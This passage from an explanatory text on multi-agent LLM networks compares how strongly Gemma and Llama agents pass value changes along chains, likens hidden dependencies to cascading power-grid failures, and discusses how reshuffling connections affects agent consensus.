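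Passaro and colleagues gave every agent in a group the same policy, so the agents differed only in position and memory. Risk is harder to judge from topology alone when a team mixes different models. In *ValueFlow*, average sensitivity was 0.61 for Gemma3-27B and 0.32 for Llama-3.3-70B. In a linear model, a chain of three Gemma agents would pass on 22 percent of a change, and a chain of three Llama agents would pass on 3 percent. A Llama agent in a central position could therefore be less dangerous than a Gemma agent nearer the edge.

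In a power grid, a failure can skip the directly linked lines and overload a distant one. Programs that share a request quota can also affect each other without a direct link. A network can still explain such failures if its links are drawn from observed or simulated failures, as Hines and colleagues did for the Polish grid. But those links depend on behaviour, so the map goes out of date when the behaviour changes.

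A static map of a network is more reliable when connections change slowly. Healthy nodes that quickly drop infected neighbours can prevent an outbreak that the map would predict. Rapid change can matter even when nodes aren't avoiding each other. For example, reshuffling neighbours kept Llama's agents from agreeing on "young" or "old". But some outcomes don't depend on a stable network. On the most unequal network, hubs reached an 80 percent success rate slightly before other agents, and reshuffling hardly changed their lead because each agent still played as many games as before.
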